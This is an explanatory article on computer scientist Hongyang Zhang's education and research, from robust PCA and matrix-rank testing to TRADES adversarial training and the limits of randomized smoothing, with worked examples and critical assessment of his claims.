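# Hongyang Zhang: education, research career and positions

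## Who is Hongyang Zhang, and what did he work on at Peking University?

Hongyang Zhang (张弘扬) is a computer scientist who works on machine learning. He is a tenure-track assistant professor in the David R. Cheriton School of Computer Science at the University of Waterloo, where he leads the SafeAI Lab, and a faculty member of the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute. His best-known works are TRADES and EAGLE. TRADES, from 2019, is a method for training classifiers to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model get them wrong. EAGLE, a series that he and his coauthors began in December 2023, speeds up large language models. His earlier research, at Peking University, was on how to recover a simple structure from a matrix of data when some of the data are missing or false.

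His posts so far:

- 2012–2015: master's student at Peking University, with Zhouchen Lin and Chao Zhang.
- 2015–2019: doctoral student in the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University, with Maria-Florina Balcan and David P. Woodruff.
- After the doctorate: postdoctoral fellow at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, with Avrim Blum and Greg Shakhnarovich as hosts.
- By spring 2022: assistant professor at Waterloo.
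- From 2025: Faculty Member of the Vector Institute.

Most of this comes from Zhang's own website. The spring 2022 date is from the earliest Waterloo course he lists there, so he may have arrived sooner. The University of Waterloo's profile, *Hongyang Zhang*, has the same sequence and adds a master's in machine learning from Carnegie Mellon in 2018. The Vector Institute's profile, also titled *Hongyang Zhang*, lists the same doctorate and fellowship. Academics usually supply such profiles themselves, so their agreement with his website is only weak confirmation.

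Zhang's degree from Peking University was an MSc in intelligence science and technology. *Completing Low-Rank Matrices with Corrupted Samples from Few Coefficients in General Basis* (Zhang, Lin and Zhang, 2015) describes it in the author note as a master's in computer science, and Waterloo also lists the subject as computer science. Neither Zhang nor his two employers name an undergraduate degree on these pages.

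Two other people are easy to confuse with him. Hongyang (Ryan) Zhang is an assistant professor of computer science at Northeastern University in Boston who took his doctorate at Stanford and was briefly a postdoc at the University of Pennsylvania. His areas include learning theory and robust learning, according to Northeastern University's *Hongyang Zhang* entry, so the two researchers' fields overlap. Hong Zhang is an assistant professor in the same school at Waterloo, but he builds systems for big data and machine learning. He was at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and then Berkeley before joining Waterloo, according to University of Waterloo's *Hong Zhang*.

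### Low rank, with a small example

Suppose four viewers mark three films out of ten.

| | Viewer 1 | Viewer 2 | Viewer 3 | Viewer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Film B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Film C | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of columns needed to build all its columns by scaling and adding. Every column in this table is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), so its rank is 1. A matrix is low-rank if its rank is small compared with its size. If viewer 2's mark for film C were missing, but we knew the table had rank 1, we could still work out the mark. The viewer's other marks, 2 and 4, are twice the first two entries of (1, 2, 3), so the missing mark must be 6. Recovering a low-rank matrix from a sample of its entries in this way is called matrix completion.

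Finding the lowest-rank way to fill in a large table is NP-hard, meaning that nobody expects an efficient general method, so researchers minimise the nuclear norm instead. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches space along its main directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. The nuclear norm is convex, so standard solvers can find its minimum.

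The substitute works in the example, where filling the blank with 6 gives the smallest nuclear norm. But if we erase viewer 3's 9 instead of viewer 2's 6, the nuclear norm is smallest at √30, about 5.5, rather than at the correct value of 9, because too much of the table's weight was in that one cell. Theorems in the field therefore assume *incoherence*, meaning that the information in the matrix is spread over many rows and columns. A parameter μ measures incoherence, and its best possible value is 1.

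Principal component analysis (PCA), the usual way to find a low-dimensional structure in data, fits a subspace by least squares, so a single corrupted data point can throw the fit off by any amount. Robust PCA addresses this by separating the data matrix M into a low-rank part L and a sparse part S that holds the corruptions. In *Robust Principal Component Analysis* (2009), Wright and colleagues considered errors that may be arbitrarily large but affect few entries.

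Suppose, however, that viewer 4 is a saboteur and enters 9, 1, 1. The whole column is now false, and no method can restore the true marks. The column could be (1, 2, 3) plus an error of (8, −1, −2), or (2, 4, 6) plus an error of (7, −3, −5), and nothing in the table favours either reading. We may still be able to recover the column space, here the line through (1, 2, 3), and identify the saboteur.

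### Outlier Pursuit

Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, proposed a method for exactly this case. In the notation Zhang later used, it solves

minimise ‖L‖∗ + λ‖S‖₂,₁ subject to M = L + S.

The first term is the nuclear norm of L. The second is the sum of the lengths of the columns of S, which is small when most columns are zero, and the number λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes treating a column as corrupt. Xu and colleagues proved that the solution has the correct column space and identifies the corrupt columns as long as the corrupted share γ satisfies γ/(1−γ) ≤ 9/(121μr), where r is the rank. At rank 10 and μ = 1, the guarantee holds when up to about 0.7 per cent of the columns are corrupt.

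They also argued that nobody could do better by more than a constant factor without further assumptions. If the points are split equally among r + 1 directions, any r of those directions span an equally good "true" subspace, so no algorithm can tell which group is the outliers. At rank 10, this happens once outliers along a single direction make up one eleventh of the data.

Zhang found an extra assumption that gets past this barrier. *Exact Recoverability of Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit with Tight Recovery Bounds*, a 2015 conference paper by Zhang, Lin and colleagues with Edward Chang of HTC Research, assumes that the corrupted columns are at random positions and point in sufficiently scattered directions. The second requirement, called the ambiguity condition, is that when every corrupted column is scaled to length 1, the largest singular value of the resulting matrix is at most √(log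 n)/4, where n is the number of columns. If s corrupted columns all point the same way, that singular value is √s, so the condition excludes a large group of outliers in one direction.

Using this, they prove that Outlier Pursuit succeeds with probability at least 1 − cn⁻¹⁰ (c is a constant) when the rank is at most of order n/log n and the corrupted columns are at most a fixed fraction of n. In the earlier theorem, the permitted fraction shrank as the rank grew. They also show that λ = 1/√(log n) works throughout this range, whereas Xu and colleagues had set λ = 3/(7√(γn)), which depends on the unknown share of outliers. This helps in practice, though the gain may be modest, because Xu and colleagues had noted that an upper bound on the number of outliers is enough to set λ.

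The word "tight" in the title is justified for Outlier Pursuit run with this λ, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2015) show in *Supplementary Material of Exact Recoverability of Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*. The number of corrupted columns cannot exceed order n, since there are only n columns. McCoy and Tropp had shown that the solution never has rank above nλ², which is n/log n for this λ, so it cannot match a matrix whose rank is of higher order. The argument does not rule out a different method, or a different λ, that handles higher rank.

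In experiments on random n × n matrices, with n from 500 to 3,000, a rank of 5 per cent of n and 10 per cent of the columns corrupted, the method found every corrupted column and recovered the column space to within about 10⁻⁷. At n = 3,000 the rank is 150, and the 2010 guarantee would have covered only roughly one corrupted column in 2,000. In a test on real data, 50 motion trajectories from one object in the Hopkins 155 video dataset were mixed with five from other objects, and the five stood out clearly.

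Strictly, the new theorem does not cover these tests either. A matrix whose columns have length 1 always has a largest singular value of at least 1, so the ambiguity condition as written can hold only when log n ≥ 16, which requires nearly nine million columns. The theorem describes what happens as n grows, and the experiments are separate evidence that the method works at ordinary sizes.

### Missing entries and corrupted columns together

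Outlier Pursuit works only on a full table, and ordinary matrix completion assumes the entries are clean. In 2011, Chen and colleagues combined the two as robust matrix completion, but their guarantee held only if the rank stayed constant as the table grew. The general-basis paper, which lists both Carnegie Mellon and Peking as Zhang's affiliations, extends their result.

As part of the extension, Zhang and colleagues allow measurements in any orthonormal basis whose elements each involve only one column, so the basis cannot mix different signals. For example, an engineer can record a few Fourier coefficients of each signal, which are weights on waves of different frequencies, instead of the raw samples.

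The other part is the rank. They prove recovery of the column space and the corrupted columns for rank up to order n/log³n, again with λ = 1/√(log n), from a randomly chosen constant fraction of the coefficients. In their introduction they describe the corruptions as a constant fraction of the input, but the theorem also caps the corrupted columns at order n/log³n, whereas Chen and colleagues could tolerate a constant fraction at constant rank. For a square matrix with 10,000 columns, n/log³n is about 13, and the theorem multiplies this by a constant below 1, so the result matters mainly for how the limit grows with n.

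The theorem also needs several assumptions:

- the low-rank part is incoherent in the chosen basis;
- the corrupted columns scatter in direction;
- corruptions and observations fall at random;
- the clean columns by themselves span the true column space, and no corrupted column's error lies inside it.

An example in the paper shows that the first of these is more demanding than it looks. The clean matrix is 10,000 by 10,000 with rank 1,000, and every entry is visible. About ten columns are then corrupted by adding an error of 10,000 to the first entry of each. Although the clean matrix is incoherent, the algorithm classifies every corrupted column as clean.

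The method fails because it minimizes an objective that is lower for the wrong answer than for the right one. Here λ is about 0.33. With exactly ten corrupted columns, keeping the errors in S adds 10 × 10,000 × 0.33, or about 33,000, to the objective. Moving them into L adds at most √10 × 10,000, or about 31,600, to the nuclear norm, because they all point the same way.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that incoherence of the clean matrix is not enough when the rank is fairly high. They require the sum of the clean matrix and a correction to be incoherent, as does the conference paper, and the correction depends on the solution of the optimisation. I think this is the least satisfying part of both theorems, because a user cannot check this condition on the data beforehand.

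### One model behind several

Robust PCA fits a single subspace to the data, but data often come from several. In a collection of photographs of many people, for example, each person's pictures lie near a different subspace. Low-rank representation writes each data point as a combination of the others, X = XZ, and finds the Z of lowest rank. Under suitable conditions, Z splits into blocks, one per subspace. A robust version first removes an error E and applies the same idea to the cleaned data, and a "latent" version is meant for cases with too few samples.

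Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Relations among Some Low Rank Subspace Recovery Models*, prove that these robust models are robust PCA in another form. If A and E solve robust PCA in its original, rank-minimising form, then A⁺A solves the robust representation problem, where A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A. Conversely, subtracting the representation model's error from the data gives a solution of robust PCA. This is because, for a fixed clean matrix A, the best Z is A⁺A, which has the same rank as A. Substituting it into the objective leaves the rank of A plus the penalty on E, which is the robust PCA objective. The argument works for any penalty on the error, and a similar one covers the latent version.

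So one can solve robust PCA and use formulas to get the other models' solutions from the result. This is faster because it avoids repeatedly multiplying large matrices. It can also give better solutions, because the relaxed versions of the other models are still non-convex, and a solver may stop at a poor solution without any sign of it. However, rank-minimising robust PCA is itself NP-hard, so the benefit depends on the nuclear-norm version finding the same solution. Recovery theorems, such as the one for Outlier Pursuit, describe when this happens.

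To speed up the computation further, the authors propose ℓ₂,₁ filtering, which solves the problem on a small random set of columns and then uses least squares to test each remaining column against the subspace found. The general-basis paper adapts this method to missing data.

They also report that the method worked in a case the theory does not cover. They drew points from five independent subspaces that together fill the whole space, so the clean data had full rank, and corrupted 15 per cent of the columns. The method identified every corrupted column in the four sizes they tried. It failed on purely random data of the same shape, and they left the question of why structure helps to later work.

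Zhang and Lin surveyed this field in a book, *Low Rank Models in Visual Analysis*, which Academic Press published in 2017, when Zhang was already a doctoral student in Pittsburgh. According to the contents list on Zhang's website, the book covers linear models for one and for several subspaces, non-linear models such as kernel methods, and convex, non-convex and randomised algorithms. Most of the applications involve images and video, such as removing noise from video, separating a moving object from its background, aligning images and filling in missing image tags.

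## What did he work on during his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon?

Maria-Florina Balcan and David P. Woodruff advised Zhang's doctorate (2015–2019) and co-chaired his thesis committee, whose other members were Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Avrim Blum. Waterloo's profile lists a master's degree in 2018, partway through the doctorate, but Zhang does not list it on his own page.

Balcan works on learning theory, the study of how much data and computation a learner needs. Woodruff works on algorithms that read only a small part of a very large input. Zhang's papers with them reflect both fields. One with Balcan is about learning from wrongly labelled examples, and one with both advisers is about checking the rank of a matrix from a few of its entries.

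In his thesis, *New Advances in Sparse Learning, Deep Networks, and Adversarial Learning*, Zhang (2019) groups this work under three aims: robustness, optimization and sample efficiency. Robustness means tolerating corrupted data during training and once the model is in use. Optimization means finding the best solution in reasonable time, even for problems where a solver can get stuck at a poor one. Sample efficiency means the amount of data needed should depend on simple underlying structure, such as a matrix's rank, rather than on the matrix's full size.

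### Testing the rank of a matrix

The recovery methods that Zhang had studied at Peking University assume that a table of data has low rank. In *Testing Matrix Rank, Optimally*, Balcan, Li and colleagues (2018) worked out how much of a table one must read to check this assumption. They presented the paper at SODA 2019, a conference on algorithms.

A tester has to distinguish a matrix of rank at most d from one that is ε-far from that, meaning that at least a fraction ε of its entries would have to change to bring the rank down to d. The paper covers non-adaptive testers, which choose all the entries to read before seeing any of them.

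Krauthgamer and Sasson showed in 2003 that reading a random block of about d/ε rows and d/ε columns is enough, or about d²/ε² entries. Balcan and colleagues reduced this to about d²/ε and proved that no non-adaptive tester can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. For rank d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the older method reads on the order of 10,000 entries and the new one 1,000, regardless of the size of the matrix.

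These figures omit constants and, for the new method, logarithmic factors, which could cancel much of a tenfold saving. The advantage is clearer when ε is small. At ε = 0.001, the same calculation gives a factor of 1,000.

Li, Wang and Woodruff proved in 2014 that a tester needs about d²/ε² entries if it reads a complete rectangular block. The new tester avoids this bound by reading a staircase-shaped region. To see why that helps, suppose we want to show that a matrix has rank above 1 and have already found one nonzero entry. Suppose also that a tenth of the other entries are telltale, meaning that each of them, together with the entry we have, gives a 2 × 2 block of rank 2.

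The telltale entries might completely fill a tenth of the rows, in which case one column and about ten rows should be enough to find one. Or they might be spread thinly, making up a tenth of every row, in which case we need one row and about ten columns. A ten-by-ten square covers both cases but uses 100 entries. The staircase consists of about log(1/ε) blocks, from short and wide to tall and narrow, each with only about ten entries.

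The tester may not have read all four entries of the 2 × 2 block. Suppose it has read a nonzero entry a, a telltale entry e in another row and column, and the entry b that shares a row with a and a column with e, but not the fourth entry x. The block has rank 2 when ae − bx is nonzero. If b is zero, the rank is 2 whatever x is. If b is nonzero, the tester takes b as its new starting entry and searches again. Zhang and his coauthors call this *rebasing*, and they extend it to any rank. It also repairs a gap they had noticed in the 2014 proof for rank 1, which two of them, Li and Woodruff, co-wrote.

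A little noise in every entry can give a matrix full rank. Zhang and his coauthors therefore also study the *stable rank*, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, so small singular values hardly affect it. They assume that no entry is larger than 1 in absolute value, which can be arranged for film ratings. Their tester then reads about d³/ε⁴ entries, or ten million for d = 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors. This more realistic test requires reading many more entries than the test for exact rank, at least with this method.

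*A Note on Property Testing of the Binary Rank* (2023) credits Balcan and colleagues with the optimal non-adaptive tester for exact rank, and *Testing the Binary Rank with Polynomial Query Complexity* (2026) still cites their paper.

### Learning from wrong labels

The paper with Balcan on labels, *Learning and 1-bit Compressed Sensing under Asymmetric Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues, 2016), appeared earlier, at the learning theory conference COLT. It considers points x that a flat boundary divides into two classes. A vector w\* fixes the boundary, and the true label of x is the sign of w\*·x. The learner sees the points and their labels, but some labels are flipped, and it has to find a vector close to w\*. Signal-processing researchers study the same problem as *1-bit compressed sensing*, where each measurement records only a sign and at most t entries of w\* are nonzero.

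Most earlier positive results were for symmetric noise, where the chance of a flipped label depends only on the point's distance from the boundary. The errors then balance out, so a simple weighted average of the points can recover w\*. The COLT paper deals with *bounded* noise, also called Massart noise, where an adversary chooses the chance of a flip separately for each point, up to 1/2 − β/2. With β = 0.2, for example, the adversary could flip 40 per cent of the labels in one region and none elsewhere, and the errors would no longer balance.

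For any fixed β above zero, the algorithm finds a vector within any chosen distance ε of w\*, in time polynomial in the dimension and 1/ε. The points must come from an isotropic log-concave distribution, a family that includes the standard Gaussian. If w\* has only t nonzero entries, the number of samples needed grows polynomially with t but only with a power of the logarithm of the dimension. This was a large improvement, because an earlier algorithm for this noise worked only when the chance of a flip was around one in a million or less.

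As Zhang explains in the thesis, the algorithm starts from a rough guess at the boundary and fits a polynomial to the labels of points in a narrow band around it, where most of the guess's mistakes are. The polynomial tolerates heavy noise, but its boundary is curved, so the algorithm then fits a flat boundary to the polynomial's cleaner predictions. Each round halves the angle between the guess and w\*, so ten rounds would reduce an initial angle of 10 degrees to about 0.01 degrees.

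The repeated rounds are needed because, as the paper proves, minimizing a single standard loss, such as the hinge, logistic or square loss, can fail under bounded noise however much data the learner has. The method's guarantee is limited, though, because it treats β as a constant, and the polynomial step becomes very slow as the chance of a flip approaches one half.

They also let an adversary corrupt any fraction ν of the labels. No algorithm can then guarantee an arbitrarily small error, but theirs keeps the error below a constant times ν, plus ε.

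### From matrices to neural networks

Later in his doctorate, Zhang turned to deep networks, at first with the optimization aim. A network's loss is usually non-convex, so training can end at a poor solution. Zhang studied networks made of many parallel branches and proved that the relative gap between the training problem and a convex counterpart shrinks as branches are added. The gap shrinks because the average of many non-convex sets is nearly convex, a geometric fact known as the Shapley–Folkman lemma. He applied the same idea to generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images by competing with a second network, and trained several generators at once.

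A small gap suggests that a problem is easier to optimize, but it does not guarantee that ordinary training finds the best solution. His better-known work on neural networks was on robustness.

### TRADES

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES. Neither of Zhang's advisers is a coauthor. Of the coauthors, Eric Xing was at Carnegie Mellon and the company Petuum, and Jiantao Jiao, Laurent El Ghaoui and Michael I. Jordan were at Berkeley. Yaodong Yu, then at the University of Virginia, did part of the work as an intern at Petuum. Zhang did part of his work while visiting the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science in Berkeley.

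The method starts from a simple identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of unchanged inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The robust error is the share it gets wrong when an attacker may change each input by up to ε. The robust error is the sum of the natural error and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary.

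A small example shows how a classifier with lower natural error can have higher robust error. The line from 0 to 1 is divided into stripes of width ε, labelled alternately negative and positive. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but its robust error is 100 per cent because every point is within ε of a boundary. A classifier that labels every point positive has no boundary, and both its errors are 50 per cent.

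Before TRADES, the standard defence was the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues. At each step, they look for the altered version x′ of an image that does the most damage, and train the network to give x′ the correct label y. TRADES instead minimizes

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′)),

where f(x) is the network's output, L measures how far apart two answers are, and the maximum is over all x′ within ε of x. The first term rewards correct answers on unchanged images. The second penalizes the network if its output changes when an attacker alters the image, whether or not the original answer was right. This pushes the decision boundary away from the data.

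The number λ sets the balance. In the striped example, a very large λ gives the classifier that follows the stripes, and a λ near zero gives the one that always answers "positive". When Zhang and colleagues raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, robust accuracy rose from 26.5 to 50.6 per cent and natural accuracy fell from 91.3 to 81.7 per cent. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, natural accuracy barely changed, probably because the task is easier.

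The training program cannot try every x′, so it starts by adding a little random noise to the image, because the second term has zero gradient at the image itself. It then takes ten small steps that each increase the difference in output, bringing x′ back within the limit after each step. Then it updates the network.

The TRADES paper proves that a loss of this form gives an upper bound on the robust error (measured relative to the best possible natural error), and that no better bound of this kind holds for all data distributions. The proof covers two classes, and the extension to more classes is heuristic. Since the search for x′ is also approximate, the theorem explains why the loss is a reasonable choice but does not certify any particular trained network. The evidence that TRADES works is therefore mainly experimental.

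### How robust the trained networks are

The main comparison on CIFAR-10 uses the same network architecture for both methods, and the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows results under AutoAttack, a stronger set of four attacks released in 2020.

| Training method | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step attack | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
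|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 87.30% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 53.08% |

In the first two columns, from the TRADES paper, natural error rises from 12.7 to 15.1 per cent, but boundary error falls from 40.3 to 28.3 per cent. This trade-off is worthwhile only if attacks are a real concern. Running the attack for 1,000 steps instead of 20 reduces the robust accuracy of TRADES only slightly, to 56.43 per cent.

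The AutoAttack figures are from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences. Both methods lose three to four points, and TRADES still leads by about nine. This matters because many defences of the period failed once researchers designed better attacks. In the TRADES paper's table, five earlier defences have robust accuracies between 0 and 15 per cent. The leaderboard's Madry network has a natural accuracy of 87.14 per cent, so it may not be exactly the one in the paper.

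### The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

Zhang and his coauthors had already used the method in a competition at NeurIPS 2018, a machine learning conference. The organisers' proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), sets out three tracks, for robust models, targeted attacks and untargeted attacks. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. The organisers repeatedly tested models and attacks against each other, so a defence also faced attacks created after it was built.

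Zhang lists first place among 396 teams for robust models, first among 75 for targeted attacks and third among 101 for untargeted attacks. Zhang and colleagues report about 2,000 submissions, and Zhang gives 1,995 in his thesis. The submission and team counts are compatible because a team could submit more than once, and 1,995 submissions from 396 teams is about five each. All of these figures come from the winners.

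They also report that their model beat the runner-up by 11.41 per cent in mean perturbation distance, meaning that attackers had to change images that much more, on average, before the model gave a wrong label. The images came from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Attackers could see only the model's chosen label, whereas in the CIFAR-10 tests above they had full access to the network. The competition is good evidence that the method works outside the authors' own experiments, but against a weaker kind of attack.

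### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

In the striped example, accuracy and robustness would conflict even with unlimited data, because moving a point by ε can change its true label. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues argue that this is the wrong model for photographs. Attackers' changes are usually too small for people to notice, and people still classify the images correctly. So an accurate and robust classifier exists, and the problem is learning it from limited data.

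They use a small example to show that adding correct data can increase a model's error. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁, so the correct weights are (1, 0), and the training data contain no information about either weight. A learner that prefers small weights chooses (0, 0). Now add a correct example with input (1, 1) and answer 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (½, ½), which moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further away. If new inputs have more than three times as much variance in the second direction as in the first, the average error goes up.

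Adversarial training adds many such examples. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced natural accuracy less as they used more labelled images, which fits their explanation.

Their remedy is *robust self-training*, which other researchers had proposed shortly before. The method is to train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, use it to guess labels for a large unlabelled set, and then train a robust model on both sets. They prove that this eliminates the trade-off for linear regression without noise, given unlimited unlabelled data.

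Unlabelled data helps neural networks a lot, but it does not eliminate the loss of natural accuracy. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised TRADES's robust accuracy from 55.4 to 63.1 per cent and its natural accuracy from 84.0 to 89.7 per cent. The latter was still more than five points below the 95.2 per cent reached by ordinary training on the labelled images alone. The gain in robustness also holds up under stronger attacks, since an earlier model that combined TRADES with unlabelled images scores 59.53 per cent under AutoAttack on RobustBench.

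This is a strong objection to using the striped example to explain what happens with real images, but a weaker one to TRADES as a method, because the improved models use its loss. Zhang and colleagues had pointed out that the second term of the loss does not involve the label, so one can compute it on unlabelled images.

### Where TRADES stands in 2026

In an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, the original TRADES network is 67th of 99 entries, and the network of Madry and colleagues is 79th. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the leading model with 300 million extra synthetic images. Its robust accuracy is 73.71 per cent, about 20 points above that of TRADES, but the problem is still far from solved. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues contrast robust accuracy barely above 70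 per cent with natural accuracy of about 100 per cent for the best ordinary classifiers.

Newer models can use the TRADES loss with more data and a larger network, so the 2019 network could rank low even if researchers still use the loss. Zhang claims on his website that since 2020, "10 out of top-10 methods" on RobustBench have used TRADES for training.

The leaderboard does not confirm this, because it lists each model's architecture, scores and whether it used extra data, but not its training loss. *RobustBench*, the project description by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, has the same top ten and does not list the losses either.

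The ten entries also represent fewer than ten separate decisions to use a training method. Two add a component to networks already in the top ten, and two combine a robust network with another one. The remaining six come from four papers. One of these, *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, in ninth place, proposes its own loss, judging by its title. Zhang's claim could still be true if he counts variants of TRADES and models built on networks trained with it, but it is doubtful that all ten use the 2019 method unchanged.

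## What did he do in Chicago, and how did he come to Waterloo and the Vector Institute?

After his doctorate in 2019, Zhang became a postdoctoral fellow at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), a small graduate institute for computer science. His hosts were Avrim Blum, a learning theorist who had sat on his thesis committee, and Greg Shakhnarovich, who works on computer vision. Zhang was still a fellow there on 18 February 2021, according to the University of Chicago's page for his talk *New Advances in (Adversarially) Robust and Secure Machine Learning* (2021).

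The talk separated two kinds of defence against adversarial examples. TRADES is an empirical defence, so someone may later find an attack that beats it. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input within a set limit can alter the classifier's answer. Zhang's main paper from Chicago, *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020), is about the limits of one certified defence, random smoothing. He wrote it with Blum, Travis Dick and Naren Manoj, and it appeared in the Journal of Machine Learning Research.

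### How random smoothing certifies an answer

Random smoothing starts with any existing classifier, called the *base classifier*. To classify an image, a program makes many copies of it, adds different random noise to each, runs the base classifier on every copy and returns the most common class. The score of a class is the probability that the base classifier assigns that class to a noisy copy.

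Scores change slowly as the image changes, because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap. Suppose "cat" scores 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, and the noise is wide enough that an attacker's change cannot move any score by more than 0.3. After the attack, "cat" still scores at least 0.5 and "dog" at most 0.4, so the answer is still "cat". This holds for any base classifier, however abruptly its own answers change between similar images.

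For Gaussian noise, Cohen and colleagues had proved in 2019 that the answer cannot change as long as the attacker's change has a Euclidean length below

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the highest and second-highest scores, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The exact scores are unknown, so the program estimates them from the sample and uses a cautious lower bound for p₁ and upper bound for p₂, as *Position* (2025) describes. With σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, r is about 0.32.

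The usual tests, however, limit the change to each pixel separately (an ℓ∞, or L-infinity, limit), and small changes to many pixels add up to a large Euclidean length. An attacker who alters all d numbers in an image by t makes a change of length t√d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 numbers, and √d is about 388. The radius of 0.32 therefore protects against changes of only 0.0008 per number, about a fifth of one brightness step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A common limit in tests is eight steps, or 8/255.

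### How much noise the theorem requires

Blum and colleagues proved that every noise distribution has the same problem for ℓ∞ limits. Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other distributions would give similarly natural guarantees for other kinds of limit, and researchers had already found suitable noise for some of those limits.

Suppose a noise distribution comes with the following guarantee for every possible base classifier: whenever the top two scores differ by more than δ, no change of up to ε per number alters the answer. Then, for at least 99 per cent of the numbers in the image, the average squared noise is at least of order

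ε² · d · (1 − δ)/δ².

The typical size of the noise therefore grows in proportion to ε√d. For the 224 by 224 image and a limit of 8/255, ε√d is about 12 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

That figure leaves out constants, which matter here. The authors did not try to optimize theirs, and with the 1/800 that they prove and δ = ½, the guaranteed noise is only about 0.6 per number. Cohen's formula gives more practical figures for Gaussian noise:

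| Image | Limit per number | σ needed if 84% of noisy copies agree | σ needed if all of 100,000 copies agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 | 1.7 | 0.46 |
| 224 × 224 | 2/255 | 3.0 | 0.80 |
| 224 × 224 | 8/255 | 12 | 3.2 |

The last column is for 99.9 per cent confidence. Even if every copy in a sample of that size gives the same result, the program cannot certify a Euclidean radius above about 3.8σ, because a few copies it did not draw might give a different result.

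For Euclidean limits, by contrast, a fixed amount of noise is enough at any image size. Blum and colleagues call this a phase transition. They also show that Gaussian noise with σ proportional to ε√d/δ gives the ℓ∞ guarantee, so the noise required grows no faster than √d. The existing method of certifying a Euclidean radius and dividing it by √d is therefore already close to the best that smoothing can do in this setting.

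*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), from the same month, gives a similar limit for noise drawn independently for each pixel. The Chicago theorem also covers noise correlated across pixels.

### Why the proof works

The guarantee has to hold for every base classifier, including one designed to defeat it. If an attacker's change v shifts the distribution of noisy copies so far that a test can distinguish it from the original with an advantage of more than δ, that test can be used to build a base classifier for which the smoothed classifier changes its answer even though the score gap was above δ. So the distribution must stay nearly the same after any shift the attacker can make.

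In one dimension, this forces the noise to spread out. If shifting the noise by ε changes no probability by more than δ, then no interval of length ε can hold more than δ of the probability. With δ = 0.1, for example, the noise has to cover at least ten such intervals.

An image has many dimensions, and the attacker's longest moves go to the corners of a cube, where every number changes by the full +ε or −ε. With four numbers, four of these moves are at right angles to each other:

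(+, +, +, +), (+, +, −, −), (+, −, +, −), (+, −, −, +).

Each move has length 2ε, although no number changes by more than ε. In d dimensions there are always more than d/2 perpendicular moves of this kind, each with a length of order ε√d. The noise must spread by about that much along every one. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of these spreads add up to a total of order d × ε²d, or an average of order ε²d for each number in the image.

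An average could still come from a few very noisy pixels among many clean ones. The proof therefore removes the noisiest pixel, applies the same argument to the rest, and repeats. The bound shrinks only slowly with each removal, so the result extends to 99 per cent of the pixels.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about the size of the noise. Blum and colleagues infer that the noise will eventually drown out the useful information in large images, but they do not prove this, and it is doubtful as a general rule. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so a network can average much of the noise away. Shrinking a 224 by 224 image to 32 by 32 by averaging blocks of 49 pixels reduces independent noise of 12 to about 1.7, which is what the small image needs at the same limit. Cohen and colleagues had already argued that larger images allow more noise, according to *Rethinking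 Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023).

One of the Chicago experiments supports the same conclusion. Zhang and his coauthors enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels a side and raised the noise level σ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The three accuracy curves were similar. This supports the √d rule, as they say, but it also means that doubling the noise did little harm when the larger image contained no new detail. The "might" in the paper's title is therefore appropriate. In his summary for the 2021 talk, Zhang said that smoothing is "provably unable" to certify ℓ∞ robustness against large changes, which is more than the theorem proves.

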